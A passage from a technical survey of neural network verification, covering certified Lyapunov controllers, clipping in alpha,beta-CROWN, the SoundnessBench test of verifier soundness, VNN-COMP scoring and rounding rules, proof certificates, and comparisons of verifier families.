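With this verifier, Yang and colleagues could use the plant's nonlinear equations directly, though still in discrete time. They trained each controller together with its Lyapunov function, using gradient descent to find states that violated the condition. They ran the full verifier only after training, and searched for the largest ρ by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval between a value that passed the check and one that failed.

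Training also penalized large weights to make the networks easier to verify. The Lyapunov function was either a network or a quadratic function with trained coefficients.

| System | What the controller receives | Variables | Controller | Lyapunov function | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Full state | 2 | Four layers of 8 | Network: 16, 16, 8 | 33 s |
| Path tracking | Full state | 2 | Four layers of 8 | Network: 16, 16, 8 | 39 s |
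| Planar quadrotor | Full state | 6 | Two layers of 8 | Quadratic | 1.1 hours |
| Pendulum | Angle only | 4 | Three layers of 8 | Quadratic | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor | Lidar distances | 8 | Two layers of 8 | Quadratic | 8.9 hours |

In the last two systems, the controller cannot measure the full state. A second network, called an observer, estimates it from the measurements. V has to cover both the true state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of variables. The lidar measures the distance to the ground along six rays, up to five metres. Yang and colleagues describe these two controllers as the first certified neural controllers of this kind.

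The box for the planar quadrotor with full state information is almost the same as in 2021, but its limit on the rotation rate is slightly higher. The proof took 1.1 hours, compared with a day in 2021, but the earlier figure includes training. The certified region is only the part of the box where V is below ρ. For this quadrotor, the older requirement that V fall throughout the box was impossible to meet, because gradient descent kept finding violations during training.

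Yang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of verifier on models they had trained with DITL's code. α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds on the cart-pole and 217 on the model aircraft, while DITL's mixed-integer verifier took 448 and 1,935. The mixed-integer verifier was faster on the pendulum, at 7.8 seconds against 11.3, but α,β-CROWN spent most of its time starting up. For the aircraft, both verifiers used the incomplete region from DITL's faulty code, so the comparison is fair even though neither run is a full proof.

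### Clipping away what the bounds have proved

When a linear bound verifies only part of a box, ordinary branch and bound splits the box and bounds both halves, including the states already verified. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) extends α,β-CROWN to remove those states first.

The upper limit in specification A shows how much this can save. With α = 1, the bound on x' is 0.25 - 0.25x, which is at most 0.1 for every x from 0.6 upwards. With α = 0, it is 0.25 + 0.75x, which is at most 0.1 for every x from -0.2 downwards. Only the states between -0.2 and 0.6 remain. On this smaller box, bound propagation gives

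x' ≤ (0.875 - α)x + 0.075,

and α = 0.875 proves the limit without any split. The slope of 0.75, which gave the best single bound on the original box, would not have removed any states, because the resulting bound is the same for every x.

With several inputs, the remaining states usually do not form a box. Zhou and colleagues handle this in two ways. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains all the remaining states, then updates the range of every neuron. Complete clipping uses the exact linear condition to tighten the ranges of selected neurons directly.

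Suppose the box is [-1, 1]² and only states with x₁ + x₂ ≤ -1 remain. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box to [-1, 0]². If a neuron's input is x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, its upper bound falls from 2.5 to 0.5, so the neuron is still unstable, meaning it could be on or off. Complete clipping uses the condition directly and lowers the bound to -0.5, so the neuron is off for all remaining states.

Complete clipping attaches a multiplier to the condition, as in the example with β above. For a single condition, the best multiplier is always one of a few values that make a coefficient zero, so the program can sort these values and pick the right one. For several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, this took 0.0028 seconds per round on a graphics processor. The linear programming solver Gurobi, even when limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy.

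Clipping also helps after a neuron split. Earlier versions of α,β-CROWN usually computed the ranges of hidden neurons only at the start, because updating them in every branch would take too long. In the β example above, the verifier therefore still relaxed the first ReLU over [-1, 1], although x could no longer be negative. Clipping reduces the box to [0, 1], where the first ReLU is always on and x' is exactly 0.

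Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on lsnc, a set of Lyapunov problems from VNN-COMP, and on the ACAS Xu networks. The table gives the number of subproblems in millions and the total time for the instances that each variant proved.

| Variant | lsnc, subproblems | lsnc, seconds | ACAS Xu, subproblems | ACAS Xu, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 142.3 | 115 | 7.2 | 281 |
| Relaxed clipping | 92.4 | 99 | 3.1 | 151 |
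| Relaxed clipping after each split | 66.4 | 98 | 2.6 | 150 |
| Complete clipping | 5.3 | 84 | 1.5 | 169 |

Each of the four variants proved 40 lsnc instances. Clipping after a split removes more states than clipping before it, because each half can use the condition from the original box.

Compared with the version without clipping, complete clipping reduced the number of lsnc subproblems by 96% but the running time by only 27%, so each subproblem evidently took much longer. Complete clipping was slower than relaxed clipping on ACAS Xu, and took more than twice as long on a benchmark of networks used in computer systems. The times without clipping appear to come from the 2024 competition, so differences in hardware may account for some of the improvement in time, and the numbers of subproblems are a more reliable comparison.

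The benefits of clipping were clearer on two harder planar quadrotor problems, each with a three-day limit. On the first, α,β-CROWN without clipping ran out of time. Relaxed clipping finished in about 58 hours after 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping in about 22 hours after 1.1 billion. On the second, which has a larger certified region, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours. In the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team claims savings of over 50% in both problem size and running time for Lyapunov problems. The quadrotor results support this claim, but the running times on lsnc do not.

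Clipping also helped with networks far larger than any of these controllers. When α,β-CROWN split neurons on the cifar100 image benchmark, it proved 126 instances with clipping and 119 without.

### Certificates in the 2025 competition

Few tools could handle the original lsnc problems, which contain the quadrotor's trigonometric functions. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the only other tool with results was PyRAT, which proved 15 instances. The 2025 competition included a version called LSNC-ReLU, in which a ReLU network approximates the quadrotor's dynamics. The problem then contains only a ReLU network, so more tools can presumably handle it. However, a proof on LSNC-ReLU applies to the approximation, as in the work by Dai and colleagues.

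Another benchmark in that competition, cersyve, concerns certificates of safety. A safety certificate has to show that the system never enters an unsafe region, and it need not show that the state approaches a target. Li and colleagues describe one common type, the barrier function. It is a function s that is at least 0 on the safe states and negative on all others. In continuous time, a sufficient condition is that

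rate of change of s ≥ -c · s(x)

for every safe state, with a constant c > 0. At the edge of the safe region s is 0, so it cannot decrease there and the run cannot cross. Like the Lyapunov condition, this is an inequality over a region of states, and α,β-CROWN can check it in the same way. In discrete time, s(x) = 1 - |x| does the job for the small controller. It never decreases from one step to the next, so a run that starts in [-1, 1] stays there.

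### Limits of stability proofs

Larger systems are difficult to verify mainly because the number of cells in a uniform grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Branch and bound avoids much of this growth by splitting only where necessary, but it still needed more than a billion subproblems for a planar quadrotor in 2025. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their systems, which have up to eight variables, are only moderate in size. Dai and colleagues had handled twelve variables in 2021, but on a relatively small region and with a small neural network replacing the plant.

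A proof also requires a suitable Lyapunov function, and training may not find one. If the verifier finds a violation, that rules out only that particular V, and the controller may still be stable. With V = |x| and κ = 0.6, for example, the condition fails for the small controller at every negative state, even though all its runs converge. The certified region can also be much smaller than the true region of attraction. Dai and colleagues simulated their pendulum from many states outside the certified region, and those runs also converged.

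The proof covers only the plant model given to the verifier. The plant network for the three-dimensional quadrotor had a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴, roughly a hundred times that of the other two systems, because a more accurate network would have been too large for the solver. When Dai and colleagues simulated the controller with the original equations, the Lyapunov function V sometimes increased during a run, which the proof rules out for the network model. The simulated quadrotor still reached its target every time, although the proof does not guarantee this for the original equations.

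## Checking the verifiers: SoundnessBench and disputed counterexamples

α,β-CROWN worked through 1.1 billion subproblems to certify one planar quadrotor controller, but the output of such a run is normally just the word "verified". Repeating the run would repeat any bug in the program, so a user who doubts the verdict has little to examine.

### Why a false proof is hard to notice

Showing that a "verified" result is false requires a counterexample that the verifier missed. In competitions, this counterexample usually has to come from another tool.

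This check failed in 2023 on a benchmark of vision transformers, image classifiers that process a picture in patches. The benchmark's proposers had already removed the cases in which they could find a violation. Marabou returned "verified" on every remaining instance, and no other tool's result contradicted it. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen et al., 2024) reports that these verdicts were unsound because of problems with an external solver.

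SAT ReLU, the benchmark made from logical formulas, has known answers. However, its networks have only one hidden layer and one kind of activation function, so it cannot reveal bugs in a verifier's code for other kinds of layers.

### Planting a counterexample

Verifiers often attack a network first and begin a proof only if the attack finds nothing. Zhou, Shen and colleagues therefore trained networks to contain counterexamples that the usual attacks miss, so that any "verified" verdict is wrong. They built each network in four steps:

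1. Generate random inputs with coordinates between -1 and 1, and give each one of two labels at random. The specification requires the network to keep this label when every coordinate changes by at most ε, which is 0.2 or 0.5.
2. For half of the inputs, choose a counterexample in which every coordinate changes by between 0.98ε and ε, up or down. This puts it close to a corner of the permitted box.
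3. Train the network to give the wrong label at the chosen counterexamples and the right label at all other points that an attack tries.
4. Attack the trained network much harder, and discard every planted instance in which the attack succeeds.

The two aims in step 3 conflict. The further the wrong label leads at the planted point, the easier the point is to find, so training stops widening the lead once it reaches 0.01. Training against a new attack also tended to undo the network's resistance to earlier ones. Zhou, Shen and colleagues solved this by training against the 300 most recent attacks on each input.

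The attacks in step 4 included projected gradient descent with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 survived, across 25 of the 26 networks. On two networks, Zhou, Shen and colleagues measured the average distance from the planted points to the nearest correctly classified input. It was 0.00026 in boxes with sides of length 1, and 0.00073 in boxes with sides of length 0.4.

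The other half of the inputs have no planted counterexample. Their purpose is to prevent developers from assuming that every instance fails.

### The errors it exposed

Zhou, Shen and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou, with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. The table lists every network on which a tool wrongly returned "verified". Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for splitting neurons and the second for splitting inputs.

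| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 9, 6 | 9, 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10 |

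An average pooling layer slides a small window over an image and replaces the values in it with their average. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, whose code treated the window as always moving by its own width. For other step sizes, the library produced wrong bounds without a warning. The developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, but its developers suspect the interaction with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine.

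The shared library also shows a weakness in comparing tools with each other, since two verifiers may agree on a result only because they contain the same mistake.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no errors, though neither could handle the transformers. A tool that proves less can also avoid errors more easily, and one that ran out of time on every hard instance would make none. On networks with one convolutional layer, PyRAT verified 25% of the ordinary instances, while α,β-CROWN verified 45% when it split neurons.

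### SoundnessBench in the 2025 competition

The α,β-CROWN team submitted a 50-instance version of SoundnessBench to VNN-COMP 2025. According to the benchmark description in the report by Kaulen and colleagues, every instance has a counterexample. α,β-CROWN found one in all 50, but this is hardly an independent test because its developers proposed the benchmark. NeuralSAT found 30 and returned "verified" on 12 other instances. CORA found none and returned "verified" on 18.

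If the description is correct, all 30 "verified" verdicts are wrong. Yet NeuralSAT and CORA received full points for them in the competition's official ranking, and α,β-CROWN received full points for its 50 counterexamples. Because of how the competition handled rounding, contradictory answers both counted as correct on at least 18 instances.

### When a counterexample fails on another machine

Single precision, a common number format for neural networks, keeps only about seven significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. For example, (1 + 100,000,000) - 100,000,000 gives 0 because the first addition loses the 1, while 1 + (100,000,000 - 100,000,000) gives 1. Two processors that add in different orders can therefore compute slightly different outputs for the same network and input.

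In the small controller, the state x = -0.80000001 slightly violates specification B, since x' is -0.400000005 and the limit is -0.4. A program that uses double precision, with about 16 digits, detects the violation. A program that uses single precision misses it because x' and the limit round to the same number.

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found cases where an input violated the specification during the verifier's run but not when they replayed it on different hardware. Because of these cases, which they had not seen in earlier competitions, they counted the results twice, officially with zero tolerance and alternatively with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

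Either rule can lead to an unfair score. With zero tolerance, a false "verified" result can be accepted because the counterexample that refutes it does not replay. A correct proof can count as an error if there is a tolerance. Suppose a specification requires the small controller's next state, x', to be at least -0.5. The specification holds because the minimum of x' is -0.5, at x = -1. But x = -1 comes within 10⁻⁶ of a violation, so it would count as a counterexample, and a tool that had proved the specification would lose 150 points.

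The choice of rule decided whether NNV or nnenum came fifth. On cifar100, a set of 200 image classification problems, NNV returned "verified" 190 times and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so they disagreed on at least 19 problems. With zero tolerance, NNV received points for all 190 and had the best score on the benchmark. With the tolerance, exactly 19 of its verdicts counted as errors, and its benchmark score fell from 100 to 0. Its total fell from 796 to 697, so nnenum, which stayed at about 740, moved up from sixth to fifth.

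NNV's errors may come from a statistical method rather than from rounding. NNV can use this method, which gives only probabilistic guarantees, for large networks, and its developers probably used it here, since α,β-CROWN could prove only 100 of the instances. On SoundnessBench, the tolerance turned all 30 "verified" verdicts from NeuralSAT and CORA into errors. SobolBox's unproved "unsat" answers account for most of the other changes.

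The organizers changed the rule for 2026. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the input must now satisfy the specification's input conditions exactly, and a fixed version of the software computes the output on a CPU. If the output violates the specification exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any "verified" verdict. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but other tools receive no penalty.

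In the example with the limit of -0.5, the tool that reported x = -1 and the tool that proved the specification would both earn 10 points. Contradictory answers can still both score, but a counterexample that narrowly fails to violate the specification can no longer cause a correct proof to be marked wrong. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the reference output is itself rounded.

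The 2026 report lists 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. These figures include missing or invalid counterexamples, so they do not measure false proofs alone. Agate, a new tool, had 955, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. Some benchmarks, such as SoundnessBench, have known answers, and the organizers are still considering whether to use them to score the tools.

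### Rounding in proofs

Replaying counterexamples matters most for search methods, because a counterexample is their only conclusive result. For optimization methods, the main danger is that the solver's tolerance can hide a real counterexample. Reachability methods repeatedly add and multiply the bounds of sets, and rounding can make the computed set slightly smaller than the true one.

Reachability methods can avoid this by rounding outwards. For example, a program that keeps three decimal places would round 2/3 down to 0.666 for a lower bound and up to 0.667 for an upper bound, so the true value stays inside the range. This makes the sets slightly larger but keeps the proof sound.

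PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic. In 2025 they ran it on a machine without a graphics processor. Their 2026 description limits the claim to CPUs, but that year they chose a machine with a graphics processor, so the claim may not cover all of PyRAT's 1,586 "unsat" verdicts. Methods that depend on linear programming have a further problem because Bak and colleagues found no fast solver that could round outwards.

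*No Soundness in the Real World* points out that a proof can be correct for real numbers and still fail for the deployed network, because the network computes with rounded numbers.

As a simpler safeguard, the verifier ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the resulting values lie within the bounds it has computed. A value outside the bounds reveals a bug, but finding none does not prove that the bounds are correct.

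### Proof certificates

A more thorough remedy would be to prove that the verifier's code is correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) considers this close to infeasible for a mature verifier, which is a complex library for several platforms. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the alternative, in which the verifier outputs its proof and a small separate program checks it, so that only the checker has to be trustworthy.

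Marabou's certificates work this way, with a tree of splits and a contradiction for each final branch. The checker described in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) also confirms that each derived bound follows from a permitted rule. Farkas' lemma guarantees that any set of linear constraints with no solution has a weighted sum that is an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 0.1. The certificate stores the weights, so the checker only has to compute that sum.

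Suppose a faulty verifier reported specification B as verified. In the branch with the second ReLU on, the small controller satisfies 0.5x - x' = 0. The constraints x ≥ -1 and x' ≤ -0.4 imply only that the left side is at least -0.1, so it can still equal 0. No other weighting of the constraints would produce a contradiction, because the branch contains real counterexamples. The checker would therefore reject any certificate for B.

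Checking certificates also catches numerical errors in the solver. If rounding leads Marabou to a wrong conclusion in one branch, the check fails there and the user receives a warning. Another solver can then prove that branch, and its proof can replace the faulty part.

The checker can have bugs too. Marabou's original checker was written in C++ with floating-point arithmetic, so it was open to the same doubts as the verifier. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved the mathematics behind it, including the use of Farkas' lemma. According to *PICID* (2025), this seems to be the only formally verified checker for neural networks. It does not support some basic optimizations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks.

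Producing certificates also slows the verifier down. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the proofs take up a lot of memory, and the verifier has to switch off any optimization that the proof format cannot express. The paper proposes proving the specification on a smaller, approximate network to shorten the proofs, but describes this as work in progress. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) instead removes unnecessary parts of a proof. Its best algorithm reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%.

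Such savings do not remove the worst case. A single input can refute a false specification, but a method that always produced short proofs of true ones would imply that NP = coNP and so settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

Few verifiers can produce proofs. *PICID* combines Marabou's proofs with those of a logic solver and writes the result in Alethe, a standard format that existing checkers can read. Bound propagation tools could in principle record each subproblem with the slopes and multipliers that prove it, and a checker could recompute the bounds. For the planar quadrotor, however, the record would have more than a billion entries. Closed-loop proofs would also require checkers that can reason about differential equations, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* notes that the necessary mathematical libraries still have to be developed.

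In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, thirteen tools returned about 13,200 "unsat" verdicts, and the rules did not require a proof for any of them. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal, as the organizers did in 2025. Two developers built the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. The organizers recorded no incorrect results for it, but its 1,947 "unsat" verdicts, like those of the other tools, have been tested only against the counterexamples that competitors happened to find.

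## How the families compare, and where they merge

All verifiers use the same three verdicts, but they differ in what else they return. For example, on specification B, which requires the small controller's next state to be at least -0.4, star sets returned all the failing states, from -1 up to -0.8. Mixed-integer programming returned the worst violation, 0.1 at x = -1. Reluplex stopped at one failing state, x = -0.9, and low-discrepancy sampling found x = -0.875 with its eighth point.

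The search family needs two rows in a comparison because a verifier that splits a problem into parts and bounds each part can prove a specification, while a program that only simulates runs cannot.

| Family | Question | What it returns | What drives the cost | How it fails | Closed loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability (NNV, nnenum, CORA, JuliaReach) | Which outputs or later states can occur? | A set that contains them all | Unstable neurons, state variables, number of steps | The set is too loose, or has too many pieces | Yes, but errors build up from step to step |
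| Optimization (MIPVerify, Sherlock, OVERT) | How bad is the worst case? | A worst case and a bound on it | Binary variables, roughly unstable ReLUs times steps | Timeouts, or tolerances that hide a violation | Yes, for tens of steps and a plant in linear pieces |
| Search by splitting (Reluplex, NeuralSAT, α,β-CROWN) | Does any part contain a violation? | A counterexample, or a proof for every part | Number of parts | Timeouts | Mostly through conditions on a single step |
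| Search by simulation (ForeSee, Ψ-TaLiRo, SobolBox) | Can a failing run be found? | A failing input or nothing | Number and length of simulations | Rare failures escape it | Yes, for anything a computer can simulate |

Reachability extends most directly to closed loops because the reachable set at the end of one control period is the starting set for the next, whereas an optimization problem grows with every step.

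### What the competition scores measure

VNN-COMP is the broadest comparison of these tools on open-loop problems. For each benchmark, the organizers score a tool as a percentage of the best tool's points. They add up these percentages, so the maximum score for the 16 benchmarks in the 2025 regular track was 1,600. The table gives the official scores from the report by Kaulen and colleagues.

| Tool | Score | Benchmarks entered | Score per benchmark entered | Instances solved | Graphics processor |
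|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 16 | 97.9 | 2,575 | Yes |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 16 | 89.4 | 2,437 | Yes |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 15 | 81.9 | 2,092 | No |
| CORA | 987.2 | 14 | 70.5 | 1,872 | Yes |
| NNV | 796.4 | 15 | 53.1 | 1,101 | Yes |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 11 | 67.3 | 1,596 | No |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 9 | 65.9 | 1,439 | No |

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools seem to be converging on linear bound propagation, run on graphics processors and combined with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN fits this description well, and so does NeuralSAT, apart from its clause learning.

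PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third without a graphics processor. It is at core a reachability method, which encloses the outputs in several kinds of zonotope. When an enclosure is too loose, PyRAT splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of larger ones. Its developers say that, given enough time, it always reaches a verdict on a ReLU network. PyRAT had come second in 2024, also without a graphics processor, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. In 2026 its team switched to a machine with a graphics processor, and PyRAT came third again.

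The ranking is weak evidence about the families. NNV solved about 500 fewer instances than nnenum but finished ahead of it, partly because it entered four more benchmarks. Dividing each tool's score by the number of benchmarks it entered reverses their order, but this comparison is also unfair because teams can leave out benchmarks that do not suit their tools.

Weighting benchmarks equally also has a large effect. The 50 instances of SoundnessBench counted as much as the 1,080 instances of safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers. If the best tool solves every instance of both, one SoundnessBench instance counts as much as about 20 safeNLP instances.

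The organizers let each team choose between machines of equal cost. One had 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor, and another had 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor. This is fair to the teams, but a difference in score can come from the hardware as well as the method. Teams could also choose different settings for each benchmark, though the NeuralSAT team says its tool needs no tuning.

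The choice of benchmarks matters even more for controllers. Only a few of the 16 benchmarks involve control, among them ACAS Xu, the safety certificates of cersyve, and LinearizeNN, which uses the image-based taxiing controller of 2021. Many of the others use image classifiers with thousands of inputs. nnenum came sixth overall, but it solved every ACAS Xu instance and tied for first place on that benchmark.

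Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and the regular track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Ladner and colleagues list α,β-CROWN first, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. All four ran on a graphics processor. NNV came fifth, CORA sixth and nnenum eleventh.

α,β-CROWN has won all three competitions since 2024, and NNV came fifth each time, but other places have changed a lot. NeuralSAT went from eighth to second to fourth, and nnenum from fourth to sixth to eleventh. The reports for 2025 and 2026 list the same version of NeuralSAT's code. If that entry is up to date, NeuralSAT lost two places without any change to its method, because the competitors, benchmarks and rules had changed.

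### Instances that only one verifier solves

A total score does not show whether the lower-ranked tools solve the same instances as the winner. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, examined this for eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers. For each classifier, he took 100 images and used the verifiers to check whether altering each pixel by up to 0.012 could change the predicted class. Each verifier ran with its default settings for up to an hour per instance.

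König measured each verifier's contribution in two ways. Let s(V) be the number of instances that at least one verifier in a set V solves. The marginal contribution of verifier v is

s(V) - s(V without v),

the number of instances that only v solves. This can understate the value of tools that resemble each other. If two tools solve the same ten instances and no other tool solves any of them, both have a marginal contribution of zero, although losing both would lose all ten.

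The Shapley value corrects for this. It is the number of instances a verifier solves that the verifiers added before it did not, averaged over every order in which they can be added. In the example with two tools, each has a Shapley value of five.

The table gives results for ReLU networks, with 2,500 instances each for handwritten digits and small colour photographs. König compared the first five tools, which run on ordinary processors, separately from the last three, which use graphics processors.

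| Verifier | Digits: solved | Solved by no other | Shapley value | Photographs: solved | Solved by no other | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 16 | 618 | 841 | 31 | 330 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 18 | 600 | 76 | 8 | 28 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 20 | 312 | 400 | 0 | 117 |
| Neurify | 871 | 26 | 265 | 915 | 119 | 411 |
| BaB | 358 | 23 | 118 | 307 | 0 | 86 |
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 966 | 1,828 | 7 | 693 |
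| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 | 903 | 1,639 | 20 | 604 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 | 440 | 2,332 | 250 | 1,066 |

α,β-CROWN solved the most digit instances of any tool, but the other two graphics-processor tools together solved all of them as well. On the photographs, BaDNB solved 250 instances that neither of its two competitors solved. König concludes that no single verifier represents the state of the art and recommends running several in parallel.

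Combining verifiers brought modest gains in his own tests. VeriNet and nnenum, with half an hour each, solved 1,817 digit instances, while VeriNet alone solved 1,799 in an hour. Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 photograph instances, while Neurify alone solved 915.

Some of the differences also come from software rather than algorithms. Each of the five tools for ordinary processors stopped with an error on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 photograph instances, mostly because it could not process the network. A tool's marginal contribution may therefore show only that it could process networks that the other tools could not.

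Problem difficulty also affected the tools differently. When König varied the allowed change per pixel from 0.004 to 0.04, Marabou contributed little on the digits for small changes and much more for large ones. He also compared all eight tools on an equal budget, cutting the time allowed on graphics processors by a factor of about 47 because they cost more to rent. With this adjustment, Marabou had the largest marginal contribution on the digits over the whole range of changes.

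In König's analysis of the 2022 competition results, by contrast, α,β-CROWN solved the most instances in every category, and every instance solved by either of the other two tools that run on graphics processors was also solved by another of the three. He attributes the difference from his own results mainly to his larger and more varied set of networks. The developers' tuning in the competition may also have contributed. But even in the 2022 data, Marabou was the only tool to solve 36 of the instances with convolutional and residual networks, while α,β-CROWN was the only one to solve 15.

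α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and BaDNB all use branch and bound and differ mainly in how they compute bounds, yet one of them solved 250 instances that the other two missed. These findings therefore do not show that the three families complement each other, and a tool's family is a poor guide to which instances it can solve. König's experiments also included no controllers, so the pattern could be different for networks with few inputs.

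### One linear program behind several methods

The families are hard to separate partly because they use each other's tools. Star-set methods solve linear programs to find the range of a neuron, and MILP solvers branch on binary variables, which is a form of search. Bound propagation and linear programming are even more closely related, because both can compute the same bound.

A verifier can bound the maximum of a linear program without solving it, by adding up constraints with suitable weights. The bound that α,β-CROWN computes for the small controller,

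x' ≤ (0.75 - α)x + 0.25,

is such a sum. It combines the triangle's two lower edges for the first ReLU, h1 ≥ x and h1 ≥ 0, with weights α and 1 - α, and adds the upper edge for the second ReLU with weight 0.5.

In the theory of linear programming, the weights are a feasible solution to the dual problem. Every such solution gives a valid upper bound, and the best one gives exactly the optimum of the original program. For the small controller, three choices of α reproduce upper bounds from earlier methods:

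- α = 0 gives 1, the DeepPoly-style bound.
- α = 0.5 gives 0.5, the zonotope's bound.
- α = 0.75 gives 0.25, the bound from the approximate star, which solves the linear program itself.

The zonotope corresponds to α = 0.5 because the lower edge of its parallelogram has the same slope as the upper edge, u/(u - l). ConvDual and Fast-Lin also use this slope and would give 0.5 here. Yet the survey by Liu and colleagues lists ConvDual under dual optimization and Fast-Lin under search and reachability.

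### The convex relaxation barrier

If all these methods approximate the same linear program, solving it exactly might give much better results. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They first brought into one framework a large class of verifiers that replace each activation function separately with a convex region. For ReLUs, the smallest such region is the triangle, so no method in the class can give a tighter bound than the linear program with triangles, if that program is also used to compute the ranges of the hidden neurons.

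They then solved these programs for classifiers of digits and small photographs, some trained normally and some trained to resist attacks, which took more than 22 years of processor time. For comparison, they used projected gradient descent, an attack that finds real violations and so limits how good a correct bound can be. Solving the linear programs exactly closed little of the gap between the faster verifiers and the attacks.

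The gap between a relaxation's bound and the result of an attack can overstate the relaxation's error, because the attack may have missed the worst input. But a relaxation of this kind cannot be exact for every network unless P = NP, because linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. The experiment also gave evidence that the error is large on ordinary networks and that faster or more accurate solvers would not remove it.

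In the small controller, the barrier is an upper bound of 0.25. This exceeds the upper limit of 0.1 in specification A, so no choice of slope proves A on the whole interval, even though the true maximum is 0.

Splitting is one way to get past the barrier, and a single split at x = 0 is enough for the small controller. But the number of parts can grow exponentially.

A verifier can also add constraints that involve several neurons. In the small controller, h1 - h2 always equals x, so the constraint h1 - h2 ≥ x is valid. At the point that gives 0.25, x = 0, h1 = 0 and h2 = 0.5, which violates this constraint. Adding it gives

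x' = x - h1 + 0.5 h2 ≤ -0.5 h2 ≤ 0,

which proves the upper limit without a split. MN-BaB combines such multi-neuron constraints with branch and bound. Finding useful ones is harder in a large network, where the number of possible groups of neurons is enormous.

α,β-CROWN adds constraints too. Brix and colleagues report that one of its newer components, BICCOS, derives them from subproblems that the tool has already proved during branch and bound. For example, once the tool has ruled out a violation with both ReLUs on, it can require a1 + a2 ≤ 1, where a1 and a2 are the on-or-off variables of the MILP encoding. This is the clause "the first is off or the second is off", which NeuralSAT could learn from the same branch. So a technique from logic and one from optimization arrive at the same constraint. In this example it does not tighten the linear program, whose bound stays at 0.25, but it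 does rule out a combination that later branches would otherwise have to consider.

### Other ways to sort verifiers

The most common alternative divides methods into complete and incomplete ones. König studied only complete verifiers because he considers them preferable for safety-critical uses. But completeness describes what a method would do with unlimited time, and a complete tool may run out of time before it proves anything. An incomplete tool may still find a proof in milliseconds, as ConvDual did on the early ACAS Xu prototype.

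SuperSimple is an incomplete method that Kaulen entered in the 2026 competition as a baseline. It first attacks the network by projected gradient descent. If the attack fails, it computes linear bounds, tunes their slopes and returns "unknown" if the bounds are still too loose. It never splits. According to Ladner and colleagues, SuperSimple finished ninth, two places ahead of nnenum, which is complete for ReLU networks. This is probably partly because SuperSimple entered every benchmark and nnenum entered only twelve.

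*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2020) sorts verification methods into four groups by the guarantee they give. For the small controller, exact stars give a definite answer, the triangle relaxation gives a one-sided bound, Sherlock gives bounds that converge from both sides, and Part-X gives a statistical guarantee.

For someone relying on a result, the type of guarantee is more useful to know than the family, but it can differ between runs of the same tool. NNV, for example, can give a definite answer with exact stars or a one-sided bound with approximate stars, and it can use conformal prediction, a statistical method, for large networks. Akinwande and colleagues divide solvers into propagative and combinatorial according to how they treat successive time steps, so this division is helpful mainly for closed loops.

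The three families are still useful for describing a tool's components. A verifier needs a way to enclose the network's possible outputs, and it may also have ways to tighten that enclosure and to divide the problem or search for counterexamples. The table sorts nine tools this way, based on what their teams told the organizers and on how the tools work in the earlier cases. A dash means the descriptions mention no such component.

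| Tool | Reachability | Optimization | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
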